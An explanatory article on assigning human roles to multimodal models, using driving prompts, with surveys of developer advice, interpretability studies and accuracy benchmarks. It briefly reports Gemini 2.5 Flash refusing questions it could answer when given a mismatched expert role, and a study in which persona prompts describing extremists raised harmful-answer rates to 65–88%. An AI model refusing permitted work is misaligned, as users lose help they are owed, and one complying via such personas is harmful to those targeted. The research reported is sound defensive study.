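# Asking a multimodal model to act as a driver: how an assigned human role changes its decisions

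## What does it mean to ask a model to act as a driver?

Before giving an AI model a task, people often assign it a human role, such as a doctor, a lawyer or an experienced driver. Researchers on self-driving cars do the same when they show a model pictures of the road. In *On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2023) took four frames from a driving clip, numbered them in order, joined them into one image and sent it to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read pictures. They told the model that the frames covered four seconds from a driving recorder and asked it, "as the driver of the car", to describe what had happened, what it had done and why.

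GPT-4V received one image and a few sentences. It returned a paragraph that began "I approached an intersection with a green traffic light ahead" and went on to describe waiting for pedestrians and then for a red light. The model had not driven the car, because the frames came from a clip from CARLA, a driving simulator, that had ended before the model received it. In a closed loop, the model's actions change what it encounters next, as they would if it steered the simulated car.

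A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Google's *Prompt design strategies* gives the example "The dog jumped over the ...", for which the model assigns "fence" a probability of 0.77 and "ledge" 0.12. A multimodal model also takes images or video, so the words it picks depend on those too. Researchers call it a vision-language model if it handles only these kinds of input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as the output for a model from 2026.

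The prompt is everything the model receives for a task. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Software that calls a model usually divides the prompt into messages. The system message holds the application developer's standing instructions, and the user message holds the current request. OpenAI now calls the system message a "developer" message. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares it to a function definition in a computer program, and the user message to the values given to that function. If the two messages conflict, the developer message takes priority.

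A role instruction is text that comes before a task and tells the model who to act as. It can be in either the system message or the user message. A persona is a role instruction that describes a particular person or kind of person, for example by age, gender, health or temperament.

### The parts of a role sentence

A role sentence such as "You are an experienced driver" can do several things at once. It can give the model a viewpoint (this is your car, this is your front camera), claim that it has a skill, assign it goals and duties, make it a member of a human group, or give it a first-person voice. A role sentence can do any one of these without the others. The prompts in the table below all use the same dashcam picture and the same question, "What should the car carrying this camera do next?", and differ only in the sentence before the question.

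| What the added sentence supplies | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | (none) |
| Viewpoint | You are looking through the windscreen of this car. |
| Skill | You have expert knowledge of driving. |
| Goals and duties | The car must reach the car-park exit safely and obey the law. |
| Group membership | You are a 78-year-old woman. |
| First-person voice | Write your answer in the first person. |

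Researchers combine these parts in different ways. Some of the prompts that Wen and colleagues published give only a viewpoint ("front-view image of your car"). Others add skill by calling the model a "mature driver". Their parking-lot prompt states a manoeuvre and a speed, and one prompt about traffic signs mentions only "a driving car" and does not specify whose it is.

GPT-4V did not consistently answer in the first person when prompted as a driver. Given a picture from "your car", it replied "You're on a city street", as if speaking to a passenger. With the "mature driver" wording, it used "I" when the researchers asked for a driving plan and "you" when they asked for a description of the surroundings. Over the four frames of one U-turn, its answers referred to whoever was driving as "I", then "the autonomous vehicle", then "the driver". Whether an answer uses "I" is therefore poor evidence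 of whether the role changed anything else about it.

When a role prompt has several parts, it is hard to tell which one changed the model's answers. Suppose a researcher adds "You are an experienced driver and this is your view of the road", and the model answers more left-right questions correctly. The claim of experience may have had no effect. The prompt also specifies the viewpoint, which settles whose left the question means, and "the camera faces forward" might have worked just as well.

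Assigning a duty can also make results misleading. A model told to be careful may call more streets unsafe because its response criterion has shifted, so that it answers "unsafe" on less evidence, while its ability to tell safe streets from unsafe ones stays the same. Counting only the dangerous streets it catches would suggest an improvement and miss the harmless streets it now calls unsafe.

With a group persona, playing the person may not matter at all. If the model chooses a lower speed as the 78-year-old woman in the table, it may simply have used her age as a fact about drivers. To check for this, the researcher runs a fact-only control, which gives the model (or a simple statistical formula) the same facts and gets a prediction of what such a woman would do, without asking the model to be her.

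### What people want from a role

The most common aim of assigning a role is to get better answers, so researchers judge the role by the model's score. In *Enhancing Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving through Task-Specific Prompting and Spatial Reasoning*, Wu and Luo (2025) used the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to enter the RoboSense Challenge, a competition on driving-scene questions. They wrote a separate prompt for each type of question, and each prompt opened with an expert role. The model was a "world-class expert in computer vision and spatio-temporal analysis" for questions about what is in the scene, and a risk analyst and strategic planner for planning questions. They hoped the roles would bring out reasoning suited to the field and keep the tone consistent.

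Other prompts use a role to fix a point of view. In the driving-recorder prompt, the question "what actions did you perform?" can be answered only if "you" refers to a particular car. A driver, a pedestrian and a police officer at the same crossing may agree on every fact in the picture and still have different things to do next. This kind of role works if the answer concerns the right car and the right person's tasks, whether or not it raises scores on factual questions.

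The third use is to stand in for real people. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), a study of American voters, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a text-only model, short first-person biographies built from the answers of real survey participants. They had it complete each biography with a vote and compared the results with how those participants had voted. A model used this way is a simulated respondent, and it should answer as the people it represents would, including making their mistakes. If a simulated elderly driver spots every hazard in the dark, it is a poor substitute for real elderly drivers, who miss some of them. A role that raises accuracy can therefore make a simulation worse, and evidence that a role serves one of these three purposes is weak evidence that it serves the other two.

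### What developers advise

The large developers all publish advice on writing prompts, and their advice on roles has shifted within about a year.

Anthropic has changed its emphasis most visibly. In documentation online in November 2025, it called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts with Claude" and promised greater accuracy in complex work such as legal analysis. But in *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025), dated 10 November, the company listed roles among techniques that newer models need less, and wrote that "heavy-handed role prompting is often unnecessary". It suggested naming the perspective directly, for example by asking the model to analyse a portfolio with a focus on risk tolerance and long-term growth instead of making it a financial advisor. The driving equivalent would be "assess this scene for danger to pedestrians" instead of "you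 are a careful driver".

The current guide, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, is undated but covers Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026. It still recommends setting a role in the system message, and adds that even one sentence makes a difference. The section on roles now says that a role "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and no longer lists accuracy as a benefit.

OpenAI's general guide is undated but appears to date from around the middle of 2026, judging by the product changes it announces. It has developers open their message with an "Identity" section on the assistant's purpose, style and broad goals. The template in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, also undated, begins with one or two sentences defining the model's "function, context, and job". The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* described this as the return of a technique that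 some developers had dismissed. But OpenAI says instructions about personality and working style should not replace clear goals and success criteria. For the newer GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (undated, covering models up to GPT-6.1) gives prompting advice on initiative, writing style, delegation and testing but does not mention assigning a role, perhaps only because OpenAI had nothing new to add.

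Google now gives roles less emphasis in its prompting advice. Its *Overview of prompting strategies*, as last updated on 4 September 2025, included "Assign a role" among its best practices. By June 2026, the corresponding page listed nine best practices, and assigning a role was not among them. The page now describes a persona as an optional component of a prompt, although its sample template still opens with a blank for one and suggests "math teacher" or "automotive expert". Google advises developers who want a role to define it in the system instructions.

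All three companies still allow for a role sentence, mostly to set behaviour, tone and context, but none of them supports the advice with measurements in these guides. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested expert roles on hard exam questions and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

### Measuring what the role did

A role instruction leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on extra examples, changes the numerical parameters that produce its answers. A model fine-tuned on driving records keeps the effects of that training in every new conversation, whatever the prompt. A role instruction affects answers only while it is part of the input, and OpenAI warns developers that text in its "instructions" field applies only to a single request. Wu and Luo chose prompting over fine-tuning, so their computer-vision expert and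 their risk analyst were the same Qwen model with different prompts.

A chat model still has a default character when a researcher deletes "you are an experienced driver" from the prompt, because developers train chat models to answer as an assistant with a certain manner. OpenAI, for example, describes the default style of GPT-5.5 as "efficient, direct, and task-oriented".

To measure the effect of a role, researchers give the model the same task and input with and without the role text, then compare the answers. This shows the difference between the assigned role and the default assistant. Sometimes the baseline even contains a role of its own. Basil and colleagues used one benchmark's standard system message, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly", in all their tests, including the no-persona baseline, so they were comparing a physics expert with a very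 intelligent assistant.

The two prompts also have to match in everything else, and in published examples they often don't. To show what a role could do, Anthropic once published two analyses of a software contract, a bland one written without a role and a sharp one written as the "General Counsel of a Fortune 500 tech company". The second prompt also included the fact that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and a request for a professional opinion. A lawyer would write a different memo with that information, so the comparison cannot show what the job title contributed.

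A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of answers, one with a role and one without, proves very little about the role's effect. Basil and colleagues asked each model every question 25 times in each condition.

When a prompt has many parts, researchers use an ablation, in which they remove one part of the prompt or system and see how much the result changes. Wu and Luo instead added parts in stages. With six camera views and only the question, their model averaged 53.79 on undamaged images. Adding close-up crops and an explanation of the image coordinates raised the average to 60.84. Rules about driving scenes, such as that an object in a rear camera is always behind the car, raised it to 61.79. Making the model reason before it answered raised it to 69.62, and using a separate prompt for each type of question raised it to 70.87.

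That is a gain of 17 points for a system whose prompts all open with an expert role, but the series doesn't show how much of the gain came from the role, because no step adds or removes it by itself. In a later step labeled "user role", Wu and Luo moved one prompt from the system message to the user message; they did not ask the model to play a user. Measuring the effect of "world-class expert" would require running the finished system again with only those words deleted.

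## How can a role instruction change a model's output?

A role instruction reaches the model only as extra text in its input. Researchers call the words and pieces of words that a model handles tokens, and the probability of each next token depends on all the tokens before it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ ... wₙ), where the vertical bar means "given". For a question about a road picture, a model without a role computes

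p(answer | image, question)

and role text, r, turns this into

p(answer | image, question, r).

The picture, the question and the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose the answer must be one of three words. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Answer | No role | "You are an experienced driver" |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| slow | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| continue | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If the software always takes the most probable word, it prints "slow" with and without the role, so the role appears to have no effect. If it draws words at random according to their probabilities, the role reduces "continue" from about 35 answers in 100 to about 20. This is an improvement when a child is in front of the car, but if the same shift appears on empty roads, the role may only have moved the response criterion.

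In longer answers, small differences can grow. Each token depends on those already picked, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

p(a₁ ... a_T | image, question, r) = p(a₁ | image, question, r) × p(a₂ | image, question, r, a₁) × ...

A role may make a model slightly more likely to open its answer with "A pedestrian" than with "The light". If the answer does open with "A pedestrian", the model generates the rest as a continuation of those words.

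All of this holds for any added sentence, even an irrelevant one, so the formula doesn't explain why the word "driver" should favour braking. Researchers look for that explanation in what the model learned in training.

### Characters in the training text

A model first learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of human writing, a stage called pre-training. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that predicting well requires guessing about the writer and the people the writer describes. In one example, a character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then added that this is incorrect. The model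 could produce the right answer in both cases, and the description determined which belief it gave Pat.

Andreas also ran a toy experiment. He generated 10,000 short documents, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Some authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions between them. A small network learned to predict this text without any labels for the authors. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the fifth token, identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, 89% of its output matched that type's beliefs.

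On this account, a role changes the weight that the model gives to different kinds of writer. If c stands for a kind of writer, then

p(answer | image, question, r) = Σ p(c | image, question, r) × p(answer | image, question, c),

where the sum runs over all kinds. The invented table follows from just two of them. Cautious writers choose brake, slow and continue with probabilities 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10, and hurried writers with 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. Equal weights give the no-role column. Raising the cautious weight to 0.8 gives the other one: for "brake", 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34. The role has taught the model nothing about braking. A real model has no such tidy list of writers, and Andreas claims only that models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of an author's beliefs and goals.

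Shanahan and colleagues describe the same process as role play, so that people can use ordinary words such as "believes" about the character without attributing beliefs to the model. In their terms, a model that writes "I have driven for twenty years" is producing what the character would plausibly say, and is neither lying nor mistaken about itself.

They warn that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor studies a single part in advance, while a language model is closer to a simulator that keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions is told to think of an object but doesn't settle on one. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A role-played driver probably behaves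 the same way. If the prompt doesn't say how many years the driver has held a licence, that number may change between runs.

### The assistant underneath the role

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models straight out of pre-training. Chat models also go through post-training, in which developers reward helpful and harmless replies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the model can already simulate.

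In the persona selection model, pre-training produces a probability distribution over characters. Each post-training example then makes characters who would have given that reply more probable and the others less probable. When someone uses the model, the prompt narrows the distribution further. A role instruction is part of the prompt, so it acts on a distribution that already favours a helpful assistant. "You are an experienced driver" may therefore produce an assistant that talks like a driver.

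Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour is explained by the character it plays. At one extreme, the model is a neutral simulation engine and all goals belong to its characters. At the other, the model has goals of its own and the character is a mask. In that case, knowing the character well would not be enough to predict what the model does.

The accounts overlap heavily, and Marks and colleagues credit both of the earlier papers. The accounts differ on how much of the assistant remains when the model plays someone else. If a role simply selects another character, then a model told "you are a bus driver" and a model asked for a story about a bus driver should be in similar internal states. If the role is added on top of a trained default, the model told it is a bus driver should still resemble the assistant, but the model writing the story need not. Shanahan and colleagues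 do not take a side, because they do not claim that characters exist as separate things inside the model.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of output from Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model: ordinary assistant replies, replies in the role of a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and stories with characters in them. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into separate and often interpretable features. In the middle of the three layers they examined, the role-played personas shared 44 features with the default assistant, and the stories shared 7. Features that push the output towards assistant-like behaviour remained partly active under the personas but were absent in the stories from the middle layer onward.

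This favours the idea that the model has a default character underneath the role. The evidence is narrow, since only a handful of features were assistant-like and the conversations were emotional, but the team confirmed its key findings on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability exercise (heads) and planning to poison a city's water (tails). The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants, the version without post-training typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances, as a pure simulator of text should. The assistant's default preferences seem to have influenced the user's words. They could influence a role in the same way, so a model playing a reckless driver might choose more cautiously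 than reckless drivers do.

### What researchers have measured inside models

At every layer of a language model, each token has a long list of numbers called its activations. Researchers can read and change these numbers while the model runs. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used them to find "persona vectors", directions in the activations that each correspond to a character trait.

*PERSONA* (2026) follows their recipe. A strong language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other suppressing it, along with forty questions likely to bring the trait out. Half of the questions serve to find the vector and half to check it. The target model answers under both kinds of prompt, and the persona vector is the difference between the two average activations:

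v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector v to its activations while it writes. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's team found vectors for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and adding each vector produced the corresponding behaviour. System prompts and fine-tuning also moved models along these directions. A role sentence and fine-tuning may therefore change the same internal quantity.

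A model can also sound like a character without acting like one, so *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores a model's tone, activations and choices separately. For example, it has one score for how generous an answer sounds and another for how many dollars the model gives away. A driving study needs to score these separately too, because a model may sound more careful and still pick the same speed.

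The closest measurement for occupations comes from Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* They asked Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same questions under six roles, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, and under the default prompt, which served as the no-role condition. For each question, they subtracted the model's internal activations under the default prompt from those under the role. The resulting vectors were stable over 30 repetitions, and even the two legal roles could be told apart.

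Sampedro Mazon and colleagues then added the vectors to models without a role prompt. An AI judge counted how many answers were coherent and fully in role. The best settings raised that share by 22.8 percentage points on Qwen and 7.0 on Llama. An ordinary role prompt did at least as well on Qwen and about 20 points better on Llama. Combining the prompt with a weakly applied vector gave the strongest role expression, 5.0 to 7.8 points above the prompt alone wherever the answers stayed coherent. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

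The two models also show that a role can be present in a model's activations without much effect on its answers. On questions outside a role's own field, the activations still represented the role, but the answers rarely showed it fully. Llama's vectors passed the same internal tests as Qwen's but barely changed what Llama wrote. An earlier study, *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025), found that role vectors could improve performance in the matching subject, but that only some of the directions corresponded to the intended role.

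In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested 275 roles on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with 1,200 answers per role. In all three models, the main difference between roles ran from consultants, reviewers and analysts at one end to bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant. The axis also exists in models without post-training, where it favours helpful human types such as therapists and consultants.

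Roles close to the assistant often changed the model only partly. A model told to be a lawyer would typically offer legal advice while still calling itself a language model. When the researchers pushed activations away from the assistant end, models took on the role more fully. With this change, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when prompted to act as an economist. A stronger push made some models mystical and theatrical.

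Some role texts have very large effects. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that describe characters likely to go along with harmful requests, such as an extremist who promotes violence. These prompts raised the rate of harmful answers across three models from 0.5%–4.5% to 65.3%–88.5%. On Qwen and Llama, keeping activations from moving too far from the assistant end cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability.

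Other role instructions differ by only one word. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) gave small models about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions under identities such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". In Llama 3.2 1B, negative descriptions lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones. The difference was statistically reliable, but too small to matter for most uses.

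Poonia and Jain then looked for where in the model the identity word has its effect. They took questions that the model answered correctly under one identity and wrongly under another, and used activation patching, which copies one component's activations from the correct run into the wrong run to see whether the right answer recovers. The most consistent effects came from patching the early feed-forward layers (layers 1 to 3), which process each token position separately, and the middle attention layers (9 to 11), which carry information from one position to another. Patching the first feed-forward layer at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as patching it at every position. The model seems to build a meaning for "bad" at the word's own position, and later layers carry that meaning to the position where the answer forms.

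*Steering at the Source* (2026) also suggests that attention is involved. In two larger models, the persona direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply at a single attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed stable. All of these experiments used text prompts, so they don't show how a role affects a model that is given images of a road.

### What changes when the input includes a picture

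In a common design for multimodal models, a separate image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into image tokens, which the model processes in one sequence with the words. The encoder usually works without the prompt, in which case a role instruction can't change the image tokens. Telling the model that it has poor eyesight doesn't remove a pedestrian from them, and no role can restore the colour of a distant traffic light if the encoder lost it.

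A role can change how the model uses that information. When the model forms an answer, its attention layers compute a weighted sum over the earlier tokens, Σ αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the content of token j and αⱼ is its weight. A model told it is the cyclist in the picture might put more weight on the patches that show a parked car's door, and one told it is the bus driver might put more on the stop ahead, even if the patches are identical in both cases.

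In most language models, the role can change vⱼ as well, but only if it comes before the picture, because a token can draw only on tokens that precede it. A role in the system message normally precedes the picture, so it can influence how every layer after the first represents the image tokens. A role typed after the picture can affect only the tokens that follow it. We can't infer the size of this effect from the design alone, but a researcher could measure it by moving the same role instruction from before the picture to after it. Any comparison between two roles should keep this order fixed.

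The role can also be given as a picture. *A Thousand Words or An Image* (Broomfield, Sharma and Kumar, 2025) invented 40 people, each defined by age, gender, occupation and city, such as a 35-year-old male chef from Paris. It presented each person to five multimodal models in four ways: a written description, a picture, a picture with a short text beside it, and a picture with the short text printed inside it. Each model then answered 60 questions about the person's age, work and location, some asked directly and some posed as everyday situations.

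The written descriptions generally came across better. In head-to-head comparisons on four of the models, an AI judge preferred the answer based on text over the one based on a picture at least 97.96% of the time. Nine human raters, who scored a small sample of GPT-4o's answers, also put text first. Text gave all five models more distinctive ways of speaking. But the scores for staying consistent with the persona, on a five-point scale, were less one-sided:

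| Model | Written description | Picture | Picture with text printed inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.44 | 3.03 | 3.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.98 | 2.97 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.79 | 1.90 | 2.55 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.99 | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.38 | 2.77 | 3.59 |

On three of the five models, words printed inside the picture beat the written description. The models therefore have less trouble with images in general than with working out who a person is meant to be from a face, clothes and a background. The larger Llama model often refused to answer, which probably accounts for some of its low scores. The comparison also favours text in one way, because the written description was a full paragraph, while the short text gave only the four basic facts. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may read such pictures better.

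The image in a driving prompt usually shows the road and not the driver, so the text has to state the driver's age, health or temperament. If a portrait of the driver were added, the model would have to work out that the portrait shows the person it should act as and not someone standing in the street.

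## Does an expert role make a model more accurate?

Telling a model that it is an expert rarely produces a reliable gain in accuracy on questions with a checkable answer. Experiments in 2023 found large gains, and at least one from late 2026 did too, but much of that improvement has explanations other than expertise. A role usually makes open-ended answers more detailed, and often harder to read. Nearly all of these results come from text questions, so they are weak evidence about how well a model interprets a road scene.

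### The early gains

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, on twelve sets of reasoning questions, with and without an assigned role. For arithmetic, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was one of its students. They sampled several replies in which the model accepted the role, chose the most immersive one, and placed the role prompt and that reply before every question.

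Accuracy rose on ten of the twelve sets. It went from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task where the model joins the last letters of several words.

The letters task shows where the biggest gains came from. Without a role, the model tended to write the letters straight away and get them wrong. As a teacher, it went through the words one at a time. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead of a role also raised the score, to 53.2%. On two other tasks that the model didn't reason through by itself, it did better with that sentence than with a role, scoring 98.8% against 89.4% at tracking a flipped coin and 73.5% against 67.7% at tracking objects that people swap. Kong and colleagues concluded that a role indirectly triggers step-by-step reasoning. Many newer models reason that way unprompted, so a role has less to add.

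Some of the role texts also contained useful instructions. For the swapping task, the model was assigned the role of a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which amounts to telling it to write down every swap. A fair comparison would have included the same advice in the prompt without a role.

Kong and colleagues then tried other roles on AQuA:

| Role | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
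| None | 53.5% |
| Maths teacher | 63.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% |
| Police officer | 59.8% |
| Farmer | 59.8% |
| Doctor | 56.3% |
| Writer | 55.5% |
| Careless student | 51.6% |
| Maths beginner | 45.3% |

The farmer role did almost as well as the mathematician role, so most of the mathematician's gain can't have come from claiming to know mathematics. Wording also affected accuracy, with four versions of the maths-teacher prompt scoring between 57.1% and 63.8%. The last 2.4 points, or six of the 254 questions in AQuA's test set, came from adding one cheerful sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics.

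Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models’ Strengths and Biases*, compared expert roles using Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Each question ended by asking which answer the model would choose "if you were" a certain expert. The model did best as an expert in the exact subject, worse as an expert in a neighbouring subject and worse still as an expert in an unrelated one. But the experiment doesn't show that the right expert role is better than no role, because the neutral comparisons were also roles, such as "student" and "average person".

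In a test with pictures, the same team had a language model describe 200 kinds of bird and 196 models of car, in about 45 words each, as an ornithologist or as a car mechanic. They removed the names from the descriptions and gave them to CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches a picture. For each photo, the description with the highest score counted as CLIP's answer. When ChatGPT wrote the descriptions, CLIP was about twice as accurate with the matching expert's descriptions as with the other expert's. Age had an even larger effect. CLIP's accuracy on cars was about 4% when the model wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

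The model playing the expert never saw a photo. Its role changed which details it wrote down, and a description like "a big car that goes vroom vroom" fits too many cars to help CLIP identify one. This is good evidence that a role can increase or reduce the knowledge a model puts into a description, but it doesn't show that a role helps a model recognize what is in an image.

### Larger tests with a no-role condition

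In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions, and later extended the study to models from 2024. The roles included 112 occupations, and relatives, friends and colleagues. Across four families of open models, no role did significantly better than asking the question without a role. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered the score. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than others. Larger models were no more responsive to roles than smaller ones.

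When Zheng and colleagues picked the most successful role for each question after seeing the results, accuracy rose considerably, but luck alone would produce a similar rise. If a model guesses among four options under ten roles, and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. To gain anything in practice, a user has to know the right role beforehand. The team tried several methods of predicting it, including trained classifiers, and these often did no better than choosing a role at random.

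Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, found that role prompts lowered Llama 3's accuracy on 7 of 12 reasoning datasets. They got better results by generating one answer with a role and one without, then having a language model choose between them. But choosing between two answers can improve accuracy even when neither uses a role, so this improvement is weak evidence that roles help.

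Basil and colleagues tested six models on harder questions. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the field score 65%, and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options instead of four. On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline on any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles reliably helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved modestly under all five, by 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a later model in the same family, showed no such gain.

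The only significant improvement on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", which raised its accuracy by 9.8 points. There is no good reason to expect this role to help with PhD-level physics, and a study with dozens of comparisons can produce an odd result or two by chance. The gain for the engineering expert is somewhat suspect for the same reason. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 might respond differently.

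Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles reduced accuracy, whereas others had found no effect. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. They suggest that the role text pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts.

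In their tests, describing Llama-3.1-8B as a helpful assistant lowered its score on social-science questions from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but lowered its score on miscellaneous subjects only from 74.2% to 68.0%. A model that had only lost access to some facts should still do about as well as guessing. More likely, the extra text disturbed how this small model chose between the letters A to D, since the test compared the probabilities of those letters directly, without letting the model reason first.

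### Roles and details that lower accuracy

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) set three requirements for how a persona should affect a model, then measured the actual effects. In the table, M(p) is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under persona p, and M(∅) is the share it answers correctly without a persona.

| Requirement | Measure | Met if |
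|---|---|---|
| Expertise advantage: a relevant expert should do no harm | M(expert) − M(∅) | zero or above |
| Robustness: irrelevant details should change nothing | lowest M(p) − M(∅) among irrelevant personas | zero |
| Fidelity: more relevant knowledge should mean better answers | rank correlation between the expected and actual order of personas | above zero |

One study tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles improved the score or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. But irrelevant details in the prompt, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, and in the worst cases lowered it by almost 30 points.

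The robustness measure makes models look worse than they usually are, because it takes the lowest score among twelve names or six colours, which will be low partly by chance. But a separate analysis of all the personas together still found that irrelevant details lowered scores significantly. A researcher who names a simulated driver to make the persona more lifelike may therefore change its accuracy.

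Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, and separately tried having them answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, more robust, but reduced the performance of smaller ones. In the fidelity results, each step up in the persona's education added only 0.7 points on average, and each step towards the right field added 0.2 points.

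Roles that imply ignorance have clearer effects. In tests by Basil and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini scored lower on GPQA Diamond when given the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler. The role of an expert in the wrong field can also stop a model from answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts per question when its role didn't match the subject, typically on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. It answered these questions without the role, so it had the knowledge to attempt them.

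Demographic personas can have the same effect without mentioning knowledge. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested four models with 19 personas on 24 datasets and found widespread differences in the models' reasoning depending on the persona's social group. Sometimes the model declined to answer as a member of a group. In other cases it answered normally but got more questions wrong, which a reader could notice only by comparing total scores. Simple changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. The correct answer to an exam question doesn't depend on who is answering, so these gaps are evidence of associations in the model and not of anything about the people it was imitating.

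Salewski and colleagues found related differences in their picture test, although the direction depended on the model. ChatGPT's descriptions of cars worked better when it wrote as a white person, while Vicuna's worked better when it wrote as a black person.

Later studies have mostly found smaller gaps. Zheng and colleagues found that gender-neutral family and social roles did better than gendered ones, and that masculine roles did slightly better than feminine ones, but the effects were small. The share of men in an occupation did not predict accuracy. In Poonia and Jain's much smaller model, negative descriptions of a student also made little difference. These studies used different identities and questions from Gupta and colleagues, so they don't show that developers have removed the bias Gupta and colleagues found.

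### Why some studies still find gains

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for expert roles. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 models on seven benchmarks, combining a role with an instruction to think step by step. The combined prompt beat both the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step" in about two-thirds of cases, with gains of up to 44 points.

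The two-thirds figure is less impressive than it sounds because, for each open model and benchmark, the team tried two preselected roles in three positions in the prompt and reported only the best of these six versions. If the six role prompts and the two baselines were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, a role prompt would get the top score 75% of the time (six out of eight). Real scores are not independent draws, but the calculation shows that a role could win two-thirds of the time without any real advantage.

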